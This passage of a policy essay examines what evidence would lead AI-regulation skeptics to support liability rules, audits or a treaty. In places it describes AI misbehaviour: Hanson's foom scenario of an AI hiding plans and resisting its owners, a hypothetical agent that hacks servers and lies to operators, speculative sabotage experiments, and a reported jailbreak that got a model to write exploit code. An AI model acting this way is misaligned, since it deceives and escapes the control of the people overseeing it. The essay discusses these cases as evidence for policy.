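This is the direction that Chow and colleagues would predict if investors had begun to expect transformative AI. But there are other explanations. Robertson reports that large technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than double the total for 2025. The American government's deficit was about 6 percent of the economy, and investors expected central banks to raise rates. The companies' borrowing does reflect expectations about AI, because they borrow to build data centres that they think will be profitable, but it isn't evidence about danger.

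Two episodes in the autumn of 2026 let economists try to separate these causes. On 15 October a scare about AI raised fears for economic growth. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni 2026) notes that the 30-year yield, which here includes expected inflation, fell by 0.10 percentage points to 5.43 percent, despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation. This suggests that investors connect AI with growth, since fear of extinction should have pushed yields up.

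In early November, AI shares fell again after the American midterm elections because investors feared stricter rules on AI and data centres. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, looked at the interest rate that markets expected for the ten years starting in 2036. If hopes for AI had pushed that rate up, it should have fallen with the shares, but it barely moved. Brooks concluded that government debt had caused the rise in long-term yields. EconoTimes reports that he had another explanation for October, when he thought debt problems in the euro zone had made American bonds more attractive.

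A week of trading can't settle the matter, but if specialists disagree about whether AI has raised interest rates at all, governments could hardly use those rates to decide when to sign a treaty.

### Why nobody can collect on extinction

The main objection to the market test is that a trader who correctly predicts extinction never gets paid. Someone who bets that long-term bonds will fall in price makes money only if other investors get scared while there is still time to spend the winnings. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI Risk* concedes a related point, that people who know neither what will happen nor when have very little to bet on. Its author had once thought worriers should bet.

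The reply is that people who expect human extinction can benefit without collecting on a bet, because they can borrow now and spend the money first. Suppose someone borrows $100,000 for 30 years at a real interest rate of 3 percent and repays it all at the end, which would take about $243,000 in today's money. A borrower who sees a 50 percent chance that nobody will be alive by then expects to repay half of that on average, so the loan seems to cost about 0.6 percent a year instead of 3 percent. If enough people thought this way, their borrowing would raise interest rates long before any disaster.

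This reply is sound, but it depends on many people acting on it. Banks seldom make large 30-year loans that require no payments until the end. Many people who fear a catastrophe would also rather save, in case they survive it and need the money. Professional investors move far more money than households do, but a fund manager earns nothing for being right about extinction and may be fired for being wrong. So low rates are only modest evidence that informed people aren't worried.

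### Which rule Cowen's evidence would justify

In his posts on models and trades, Cowen does not name a model result, option price or interest rate that would lead him to support an international rule. He specifies the evidence he wants and who could observe it, but not what should follow from it.

Cowen's March 2026 column comes closer to saying what would lead to stricter rules, though only domestic ones. According to Marginal Revolution, he thinks the United States already regulates AI informally, with leading companies keeping the security agencies informed about their progress. If the agencies saw something very concerning, he expects they would tell the president and Congress, which would probably lead to stricter formal rules. He doesn't promise to support those rules, but he thinks the current system has worked fairly well. Because the agencies could see a dangerous ability before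 a model's release, this evidence might arrive with months left to act.

He is less encouraging about agreements with rivals. The Free Press introduced another of his columns that month, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, by warning that America's enemies won't put the brakes on AI. A security agency's report on an American model wouldn't change that. By Cowen's reasoning, supporters of a treaty would probably also need evidence that China was willing to slow down to justify it. Cowen answered "Not much" in August when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

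### Hanson's foom liability

Hanson would rather not let policy depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. He looks for rules that would help a lot if the danger is great and do little harm if it is small. *Foom Liability*, his 2023 proposal on his blog Overcoming Bias, is named after a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely fast. The system finds a huge improvement that nobody else knows about, and its abilities grow many times over. Its values also change, but its owners don't notice or act until it can hide its plans or resist them, and it then kills everyone.

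Hanson thinks the scenario is unlikely because so many things have to happen together. For the same reason, he expects many more near misses, such as an AI that tries to deceive its owners and fails. If companies have to pay heavily for near misses, they will also work to prevent the extreme case.

Drivers usually pay for an accident only if they were careless. People who use dynamite or keep tigers must pay for any harm, however careful they were, because courts can't easily judge how much care is enough. Lawyers call this strict liability, and Hanson would apply it to certain harms that AI causes. He would also require insurance, so that companies could pay, and would increase the damages according to a formula:

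*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

*D* is what the company owes and *H* is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers choose *M*, which is more than zero, and *F*, which is more than one. *N* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deliberately deceived people.
- Its owners were negligent in monitoring it.
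- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from others.

Suppose lawmakers set *M* at $1 million and *F* at 2. A company's AI agent breaks into another firm's computers, takes over some of its servers and lies to its operators about it. Repairs cost the firm $4 million. Three conditions apply, because the AI acted as an agent, deceived people and stole property, so the company owes ($1 million + $4 million) × 2³ = $40 million. If the company had also failed to monitor the agent properly, it would owe $80 million. If all eight conditions applied, it would owe $1.28 billion. Because of *M*, the company would owe about $8 million under the original three conditions even if the repairs had cost only $10,000.

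The formula could encourage companies to avoid collecting evidence. If this company kept no records, a court might add a condition for negligent monitoring but lack the evidence to count the deception or the theft. *N* would then fall from three to two, and the damages from $40 million to $20 million. Hanson's plan would work better with a rule requiring companies to keep records, and perhaps to report near misses, since a near miss may leave no victim who could sue.

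In a LessWrong discussion titled *Foom Liability*, one reader objected that nobody can sue after extinction. Another replied that Hanson explicitly relies on near misses. That is correct, but the payments might need to be enormous. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses for every extinction, and a court values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. Companies would then have to pay $8 trillion per near miss for liability to reflect the full danger. In a response to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, a supporter of the idea suggests that the most ambitious AI companies worldwide should insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Even $100 billion is an eightieth of $8 trillion. Liability at that level could make companies much more careful, but they would still face only a small part of the risk they might impose on everyone else.

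Compulsory insurance would also put a market price on the danger, a benefit Hanson doesn't mention. If an insurer charges $200 million a year to cover a single $10 billion loss, it probably thinks the chance of that loss is no more than 2 percent a year. If the price rose to $2 billion, the insurer would probably think the danger had grown. Unlike interest rates, this price would rise with the danger and not with expected growth. Governments could see it before a catastrophe, so a skeptic who trusts markets could name an insurance price above which a stronger rule would be justified.

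### What would justify more than liability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most convinced that advanced AI would kill everyone, commented on Hanson's plan, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." A worldwide regime would be an international rule, and it has a precedent in a 1972 treaty that makes countries strictly liable for damage their space objects cause on the ground. Hanson includes the comment but doesn't say whether he would support such an agreement for AI.

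Hanson also doesn't say what would persuade him to go beyond liability. Buterin, who would also start with liability, describes the pause he would support next. Hanson seems to have designed his plan to avoid the question. People who disagree about the danger could accept the same formula and argue only about *M* and *F*, and new evidence would presumably change those numbers. But large enough numbers would amount to a ban. With *F* at 10 instead of 2, the company in the example would owe $5 billion for $4 million of harm, and few companies would release an AI agent on those terms. The supporter who suggested compulsory insurance at first thought the plan was a near-total ban.

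In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) observes that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a thing before working out how to control it, because control depends on the details. In the year 1000, nobody could have usefully planned how to control cars. This suggests he would want to see a dangerous kind of AI in operation before supporting specific controls on it. If AI improves gradually, early, weak examples could provide years of warning, but in the foom scenario the first clear example might also be the system that escapes control.

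## Dean Ball: regulating at the last possible moment

Like Hanson, Dean Ball wants to see what a technology looks like before governments write rules for it. But Ball has already changed his mind about one kind of AI law and explained why, so readers can check which evidence changed his views and by how much.

In a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. He had recently spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy.

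### Two California bills

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as an attack that caused mass casualties. The state could have sued developers who didn't comply. Early drafts would also have created an office to oversee them.

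Ball began writing against the bill in February 2024, the day after its text appeared. He thought the compute threshold would soon be out of date and the liability rules were premature. He also expected other groups to take over the new office. Once AI threatened teachers' jobs, for example, he thought their unions would try to use an office meant to prevent pandemics and cyberattacks to fight AI in classrooms. Late amendments brought him closer to supporting the bill, but he was still less sure than its sponsors what the catastrophic risks were.

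Other, harsher opponents mocked the shutdown requirement as science fiction and accused the sponsors of imagining a rogue AI that nobody had seen. This complaint persisted after the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball recalls a leaked draft executive order that called AI's catastrophic potential a "purely speculative suspicion".

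SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks from their most powerful models, including those they use only internally, and what they do, if anything, to reduce those risks. The law doesn't prescribe specific safeguards, but developers must follow the safety plans they publish. It also protects employees who report dangers. Ball supported SB 53, although it kept the compute threshold he disliked.

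### A capability that changed his mind

About a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Ball tried it and decided that superhuman mathematical reasoning, and probably superhuman coding, were "well within sight", which made the dangers that SB 1047 addressed seem less distant.

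Any paying ChatGPT user could observe this evidence. It didn't require anyone to get hurt, and it came before criminals could do much with the new abilities. One of Ball's predictions about where those abilities would lead has since come true. He told Wiblin that AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with stronger versions of existing models and a lot of searching. Fourteen months later, in November 2026, researchers used AI to prove it.

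But a capability result gives little indication of which harm to expect. A model that is brilliant at number theory may be no help to someone growing a virus, and only a test of marginal risk would show whether it is. Ball also recognised the importance of o1-preview after he saw it. He hadn't said beforehand that a certain score in mathematics would change his position, so readers can't infer from his example which result would change it next.

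It is also hard to say how much o1-preview mattered. Ball gives other reasons for his shift, including better relations with the people behind SB 1047. SB 53 was also milder than SB 1047, which may be the main reason he accepted it. He doesn't say whether he would have supported SB 1047 after seeing o1-preview.

He points out that the veto did little damage, since no catastrophe has happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is true, but even if the chance of such a catastrophe were 1 percent a year, a year without one would still be likely.

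### Why he prefers to wait

Ball thinks democratic governments should mostly wait to act until people notice a problem and demand a response. He knows this makes people angry, but he thinks officials who try to anticipate problems tend to guess wrong. He told Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that an early rule shapes which companies, products and institutions develop, and they then make the rule hard to change.

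His first example is open-source AI. Ball worries that a few AI companies could become far too powerful, and he thinks models that anyone can download might prevent this. A law that made such models too risky to publish could therefore create the concentration of power he worries about. He admits that he might be wrong and open-source AI might turn out to be terrible, but he thinks nobody knows enough yet to choose.

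Another example is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. Suppose an AI system has to drive a construction machine it has never seen. Developers might make this possible by letting the system hold far more information in its working memory while its underlying model stays the same. A regulator could then test the model once and expect the result to remain valid. Or developers might find a way for the model to change itself as it learns, in which case it might be different a week after the test. Ball doesn't want a law that assumes either outcome.

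He also expects AI to change government, so he sees little point in extending old agencies' authority to a technology that may soon make better institutions possible.

Ball therefore wants more confidence before setting public policy than before making a private decision. He is willing to bet on his view of the future in financial markets, as Cowen asks people worried about AI to do. But he thinks 60 or 70 percent confidence is too little to justify imposing that view on everyone else.

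Whether 70 percent is too little depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a rule does good worth *B* if its author is right about the future and harm worth *C* if the author is wrong. With confidence *p*, the rule is worth adopting when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

At 60 percent confidence, the rule fails this test only if *C* is more than 1.5 times *B*, and at 70 percent, only if *C* is more than about 2.3 times *B*. So Ball's position makes sense if a mistaken rule would do roughly twice as much harm as a correct one would do good. That is plausible for a licensing agency that nobody could later abolish, but much less so for a duty to publish a safety plan, which probably explains why he accepts the duty but not the agency.

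### When he would act early

Ball makes exceptions for well-understood problems. His best example is post-quantum cryptography. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe that a large quantum computer could break the codes that protect most digital communication. Nobody has built a computer that can do this, but governments and companies have already developed replacement codes, and Apple uses one in iMessage. The threat is specific, the damage would be enormous, and the solution is useful whenever the threat arrives.

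He puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same class, though the problems are less precise. In government he worked on rules that would require companies selling custom DNA to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. He knows a terrorist could evade these checks. If companies screened only orders longer than 50 letters of genetic code, someone could order many 49-letter pieces and join them together. So he would add other defences, such as safeguards in AI models, cleaner indoor air, routine monitoring for new pathogens and faster vaccine production.

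Ball also makes an exception for transparency because he thinks it helps in almost any future. It lets the public learn what companies have found and forces the companies to think about what they put in writing, since a court may read it later.

Ball accepts the standard argument for regulating catastrophic risks, which is that liability alone handles them badly. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the threat of a lawsuit gives the company little reason to prevent an even larger one. This is also a problem for Hanson's plan.

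One of his exceptions is international. He told Wiblin that human oversight of automated military systems "seems like the most tractable area of potential international collaboration". He didn't ask for proof of harm first. He reasoned that most international statements on AI already mention responsible military use, and he doubted any democratic leader would want to hand such decisions to a machine. The failure of the weapons talks in November 2026 suggests he was too optimistic, at least about a treaty, since governments can agree that humans should stay in control but still refuse to be held to it.

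### The debate over a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and strong public support for building it. The following month, Ball debated the statement with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute.

Ball first objected that a law would have to define superintelligence. He expects that by about 2030 an AI system could solve the great open problems in mathematics, speed up several sciences and reason about law better than any lawyer, without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. A ban might forbid that system. He also argued that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If a ban let only one approved group do this, that group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental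 cartel". And he doubted that governments would cooperate well enough to enforce a ban.

Tegmark replied that a law needn't define superintelligence. It could list outcomes that society won't accept, such as the overthrow of the government, and require companies to show that their systems are unlikely to cause them. He compared this to the rules for nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years.

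This answers the problem of definition, but Ball replied that AI is so general that a regulator could end up judging its effect on almost everything. He imagined a law that had the nine Supreme Court justices vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support it, but he wouldn't worry about the outcome, because he thinks they would clear every model. He would worry if union representatives and other interested groups voted on whether a model might cause any kind of harm, since they might block a useful one to protect jobs.

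The thought experiment suggests that Ball objects less to a narrow test for catastrophe than to the likelihood that it would be broadened. He also said he was open, depending on the details, to requiring AI companies to give guarantees based on tests of their models. But he thinks every regime that requires permission in advance has to meet a high burden of proof, and he didn't say what would meet it for AI.

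Podcaster Liron Shapira, who hosted the debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, asked both men how likely an extinction-scale catastrophe was. Tegmark said over 90 percent if governments did nothing. Ball put the chance that AI systems would take control and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent.

If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, Ball's 0.01 percent chance of it would still amount to 800,000 deaths on average. A rule that removed the danger with few drawbacks would be well worth having. His case against a ban must therefore also depend on the ban's drawbacks and whether it would work. He fears that licensing would make tyranny more likely, with a small group in control of AI and most people left with little power over their own lives. By his estimates, a ban that raised the chance of permanent tyranny by even 1 percentage point could easily do more harm than good.

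Ball also thinks companies would refuse to release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a morning sickness medicine that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have sold it either if they had understood what it did.

### AI that helps to build AI

Three months later, in February 2026, Ball found a new reason for government to look more closely at AI companies. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes how the leading companies have begun to automate their own research. Ball expected their effective workforces to grow from thousands of people to hundreds of thousands of AI agents within a year or two, almost entirely "behind closed doors".

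Ball didn't know how much difference automating AI research would make. He cited an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that better methods make each company's computing power about four times as productive every year, which Ball expressed as 400 percent. Automation might raise that to 480 percent if human researchers have already found most of the improvements, or to 4,000 percent if many remain and there are ten times as many researchers to find them.

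The second essay, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, describes a range of outcomes from automating AI research, and Ball considered both ends possible. At the slow end, companies would release noticeably better models every one or two months instead of every three or four. At the fast end, they would reach something like superintelligence within a few months to two years of automating research in earnest.

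Ball asked for a way to check what the companies said. He didn't ask for binding safety standards, because he doubted that officials could design any that would improve on what the companies were already doing.

SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act have no such mechanism. Ball compares them to a law that makes Walmart publish its income but provides no auditors to confirm the figures. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. Nobody had both the authority and the trust to settle the dispute quickly, so people argued about it online.

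Ball wanted private experts to verify such claims under federal oversight, and he thought the time for this would come within a year or two. He said the approach could fail if the checks cost too much for new companies, the verifiers became too friendly with the industry, or the process turned into mere paperwork.

### Auditors for the laboratories

By June 2026, Ball was more specific and more urgent. The government had begun restricting the release of new models because of their hacking abilities, under an executive order that he considered a disguised licensing system. He opposed the method but wrote that the administration was right to want action on catastrophic risk. He also regretted not fighting harder, while in the White House, against officials who dismissed the danger.

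*What Should Be Done* proposes a federal version of the state transparency laws. Private auditors would then check whether the largest AI companies followed their own safety plans and how they managed AI that improves itself. The government would certify the auditors, as it does in accounting. It could require companies to pass an audit or reward those that did, for example by buying only their models or protecting them from some lawsuits. Ball expects that insurers and large customers would avoid companies that failed, so even a voluntary audit might be hard to refuse.

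The rules would apply to companies rather than individual models, an idea Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had developed a year earlier in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A law might cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced AI. Ball prefers this to a compute threshold because better methods keep reducing the compute a given ability requires. Such a law would also cover what a company does with a model before release, which matters if the most dangerous use of AI is to build more AI.

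This is a good answer to the problem of outdated thresholds, but it would be harder to use in a treaty. American companies report their research spending to the tax authorities, who can check it. A military laboratory in Beijing or Washington files no tax return, and its government could hide its budget. Inspectors can at least look for the chips, which is one reason Scher and colleagues based their agreement on compute.

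Ball hopes that other governments would accept the auditors' findings, so that American companies wouldn't face separate checks in the European Union. He thinks foreigners would trust a private body more than an agency tied to American foreign policy. This would be a form of soft law between friendly governments. Saving companies money would be enough to justify it, without proof of catastrophe.

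The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, agreed with much of Ball's account of the situation but called his proposal "the least you can do". The proposal relies at first on safety plans that the companies write for themselves, so a company with a weak plan could pass its audit. Ball accepts this criticism but answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent plan, and that auditors working inside the companies would learn what good practice looks like.

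Ball has a stake in how this develops. Ball (2026) announced in *That Untravell'd World* that he would join OpenAI on 6 July to lead a new team on frontier AI policy. He has also disclosed a small share in a company that insures AI risks and could gain from a system of audits. He had advocated private oversight long before he took the job, so the job doesn't explain that view. But a rule that starts from the companies' own safety plans suits his employer better than a limit on what it may build. Any later change in his views will also be harder to attribute to evidence alone.

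### What would justify a treaty

New AI capabilities moved Ball from opposing SB 1047 to proposing federally certified auditors in less than two years. But at each step he asked for more information about AI companies, not limits on what they could develop. His history therefore doesn't show that another impressive model would persuade him to support a treaty with such limits.

Wiblin asked Ball what the right policy would be for someone who feared rogue AI, a system that turns against humanity on its own. Ball said a global pause would follow naturally if models might awaken during training and kill everyone, and if making them safe would take a century or was impossible. He doubts those assumptions and thinks a pause is "effectively impossible" anyway.

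Under milder assumptions, where rogue AI was simply a real threat, he thought governments would need to monitor the world's compute and license large purchases, treating chips like uranium. They would also need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, because a single malicious developer could endanger everyone. He thinks this would have very serious drawbacks, since it would mean global governance and far more surveillance of private life.

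This is more useful than most skeptics' statements because it connects a particular danger to a particular rule. But Ball doesn't say what evidence would convince him that the danger was real, though his reasons for doubting it offer some clues. He thinks an AI that wanted power would do better to get rich through trade than to use violence. He also thinks someone would probably have to build a rogue AI on purpose, and that it will be decades before AI is connected to enough of the physical world to take over.

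It seems to follow that three kinds of evidence should worry Ball. The first would be experiments in which models used sabotage even when honest work would have served their goals just as well. The second would be sabotage by models whose developers had tried hard to prevent it. Laboratory tests could reveal both before the models were released. The third would be the rapid spread of AI-controlled robots and weapons, which anyone could see but would leave less time to act.

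By June 2026, Ball had cut his forecast for skilled robotic hands to about eight months because of advances in AI models that simulate the physical world, according to The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Robots would still take much longer to reach every factory and army, but the decades he was counting on now look less certain.

In the same interview he was cautious about self-improving AI and wanted to "measure twice and cut once". He was interested in a letter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, telling AI companies that it wouldn't treat a narrow agreement to slow down as an illegal cartel. The letter would make a voluntary slowdown easier in the United States, but it couldn't bind Chinese companies.

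Ball came closest to endorsing a treaty near the end of the 80,000 Hours interview. Wiblin suggested that the United States and China could keep competing over ordinary uses of AI but promise each other not to build superintelligence prematurely, which he thought would be in both countries' interests if they believed there was a problem. Ball replied, "I agree with that, yeah."

Taken literally, this is a stronger rule than any he supports at home, since it would restrict what companies could develop. But he didn't say what would count as premature or who would check. Two months later he told Tegmark that he doubted governments would cooperate on a ban, and that slowing down while others didn't would have major downsides. The two positions are compatible if he would accept a mutual promise that both sides could verify. He may also have been agreeing only with the general idea.

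Ball wanted American and Chinese officials to start by talking regularly about what AI systems can do and how to test them, and he did not require further evidence before they began. A year later, the two governments agreed to a dialogue.

### Whether waiting misses the deadline

Wiblin mainly objected that a government that waits until it can see a danger clearly may have no time left to deal with it. Rules need people and institutions to enforce them. Governments that adopt rules early can also find and correct mistakes in them, as a technology company does with a new product. And because AI keeps changing, governments may never see the danger clearly.

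Ball answered that early rules depend on assumptions that are likely to be wrong, and that governments should concentrate on measures that would help whatever happens. This is a good reason to choose early rules carefully, but it doesn't show that there will be time to prepare the rest later. Ball didn't say how long that would take or how anyone would recognise the last possible moment.

When Tegmark pressed him on the same point, Ball described how safety standards usually develop in the United States. People use a technology, some of them get hurt, and courts decide who pays. Companies gradually agree on good practice, the government writes it into official standards, and eventually an international body adopts them. He expected this to take a decade or more for AI. Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, and Ball said, "Maybe. Yes."

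That may be acceptable to someone who puts the chance of doom at 0.01 percent. But in this sequence the international standards come last, after the harm has happened, so it can't prevent a first disaster that nobody survives.

SB 53 is a rough guide to how long even a modest response takes. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the law was in force by the time GPT-5.3-Codex appeared in February 2026, about 17 months later. California moved quickly for a legislature, and it had SB 1047 to build on. Ball says a better model has recently arrived every three or four months, a rate at which companies would release four or five new models in 17 months. If automated research cuts the interval to one or two months, they would release between eight and 17. A treaty would presumably take longer than a state law that only requires companies to publish their plans.

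The events of June 2026 also count against waiting. The government reacted late, to a visible danger, and Ball complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. He blames the officials who had dismissed the risks for a year, and says people in AI policy had long wanted to warn the government early so that it wouldn't overreact later. In saying so, he concedes much of Wiblin's argument, because a government can respond well at the last moment only if someone has already prepared the response.

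Certified auditors would be a form of preparation, because they could learn how to inspect an AI company before anyone decided whether to limit what it built. Governments could later use the same skills to check an agreement. Ball suggested his plan for the 6 to 18 months after June 2026, and admitted that the law and the auditors would take time. Even if the United States had both by the end of 2027, the auditors would be inspecting American companies. An agreement with China against premature superintelligence would need inspectors with the same access in Chinese laboratories, and Ball's plan doesn't provide for them.

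## Conditions on the regulator: competence and limits on power

Ball prefers private auditors partly because he doubts that officials know enough to write good safety standards. Many libertarians share this doubt, and some also fear that any institution powerful enough to control AI would abuse that power. Proof that a model is dangerous doesn't relieve either worry, because both are about the regulator.

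### Broughel's test for a rule

A detailed account of what competent regulation would require is the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, which the economist James Broughel wrote in 2023. He complains of "ready, fire, aim" rulemaking, in which officials choose a solution before they understand the problem or know that there is one. His alternative comes from standards that American agencies are already supposed to follow, in an executive order that Bill Clinton signed in 1993 and in government guidance from 2003. It has four steps:

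1. Demonstrate that a problem exists. Officials must identify a failure of the market or of government, prove that it is severe or systemic, and support their explanation of its cause with evidence.
2. Define the desired outcome. They must choose a measurable goal, the data that will track it, and milestones along the way.
3. List the alternatives. These include doing nothing, relaxing existing rules, voluntary standards and compulsory disclosure.
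4. Rank them. Officials can compare costs with benefits, compare the cost of each way to reach the same goal, or weigh the risks a rule removes against those it creates.

Broughel illustrates the search for causes with facial recognition software that misidentifies people of one race more often than others. Auditors who correct each mistake by hand leave the cause in place, and better training data would probably fix it. For the safety of self-driving cars, he lists nine options, from no action to a federal database of accidents. A regulator who considered only compulsory testing, with a choice of pass marks, would overlook most of these options.

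Broughel applies the steps to acts of Congress and to proposals from international bodies, so this condition covers treaties directly, which few of the others do. If governments proposed a treaty requiring every frontier model to pass a hacking test before release, his framework would require them to show that AI models, rather than old software, are causing more computer break-ins at hospitals, for example. They would need a goal, such as halving successful attacks within three years. They would also have to compare the treaty with simpler measures, such as paying hospitals to update their computers. Anyone could read and judge the analysis, and governments could finish it before a catastrophe if smaller attacks supplied enough data.

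Broughel treats any scheme that requires permission to enter a market, such as licensing, with "extreme skepticism" unless its supporters can show a clear path to success, flexibility for small companies and open-source developers, and an easy way to repeal it. He suggests, for example, a sunset provision that would make a licensing law hard to renew without strong evidence that it works. In 2023 he thought nobody had offered anything of the kind. But treaty drafters could meet these requirements without waiting for an accident.

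### The lesson from Kyoto

The first step is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody can collect a series of extinctions to show that the problem is systemic, so Broughel treats extinction separately. He turns to the debate over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that committed industrialised countries to limiting their greenhouse gas emissions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute published a book that year on whether the United States should join, and the institute's founder, Fred Smith, wrote the last chapter.

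Broughel asks the same three kinds of question about artificial general intelligence that Smith asked about global warming. The scientific question is whether and when anyone will build it. The economic question is how much harm it would do. The political question is whether any policy could prevent that harm at a reasonable cost. To show that the risk is existential, someone would have to demonstrate that widespread and irreversible harm is possible and "relatively likely under certain conditions". Broughel accepts that bans, strict licensing or audits might make sense if someone showed this.

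Even then, Broughel wouldn't assume that prevention is best. The alternative, resilience, means letting markets make society richer so that it can cope with many kinds of danger. A pause might stop careful companies while North Korea or a terrorist group carried on. Broughel compares the two strategies in eight scenarios, which vary in how dangerous the technology is and what a policy could achieve. He finds resilience better in four and prevention clearly better in none, so he suggests resilience as the default.

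Counting scenarios is a poor way to choose, because it gives a harmless technology the same weight as one that could kill everyone. Seat belts make no difference on most journeys, but they are worth wearing because they prevent injuries on the few that end in a crash. Wealth makes a country more resilient by helping it rebuild after a flood or a cyberattack, but it can't help after extinction because there would be no survivors. Broughel himself says society may have only one chance to get the policy right.

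The United States stayed out of Kyoto, and he is too generous when he adds that it still roughly met what would have been its target. The target was an average of 7 percent below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012, and American emissions in those years were still above that level. They fell further later, partly because power companies replaced coal with cheap natural gas, so markets produced some of the cuts the treaty called for, but after the target period.

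The comparison with climate change is weakest on timing. Broughel says it was unclear in the 1990s whether the planet was warming, and scientists now tend to agree that it is. Because the climate changes over decades, a government that waited for this agreement could still limit the damage. But AI might go from uncertain to dangerous in a year or two. Broughel assumes there will be early signs of trouble before an AI apocalypse, and his approach depends heavily on this assumption.

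### Pascal's mugging

Broughel warns that fear of extinction can end any argument about costs. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that the infinite reward of heaven makes belief in God worthwhile even if God probably doesn't exist.

Suppose an activist claims that a rule would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, the rule would save eight lives on average. If a government will spend $10 million to save a life, the rule is worth $80 million. The activist then adds everyone who might live in the future, say 10¹⁶ people. The same reduction now saves 10 million lives on average and is worth $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output. Nobody can check the figure of one in a billion. If the activist had claimed only one in a trillion, the rule would still be worth $100 billion.

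Broughel recommends setting the cost-benefit calculation aside in such cases and asking for evidence that the problem exists and that the solution would work. This is a sensible defence against invented numbers, but it doesn't apply to everyone who fears extinction. If a specialist puts the risk at 1 percent and a treaty would halve it, the treaty would save 40 million living people on average, without counting future generations. A skeptic can dispute the 1 percent, but risk estimates of that size are ordinary.

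The mugging can also be used against regulation. Someone could claim that a testing law has a one in a billion chance of leading to a permanent world tyranny, add up the future lives the tyranny would ruin, and reject the law however much good it did.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave skeptics a real case of AI regulation to judge. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack computers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

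The agencies also had to design a voluntary programme with the developers. A company could let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government would choose together. The section ends with an assurance that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or permission before release.

The programme was a compromise. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes that the May draft allowed the government 90 days with a model and that some in the industry wanted 14.

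A week after the signing, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

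The department acted under its existing power over exports, not under the new order. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the order's testing process couldn't have started by then. The agencies still had 50 days to create it.

The reason for the ban was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used it to make Fable find software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, this jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government's letter didn't give enough detail for anyone to check the government's conclusion.

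Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the ban on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable the next day, after 19 days without it.

On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies received access the next day. OpenAI cooperated but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under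 restrictions* (2026).

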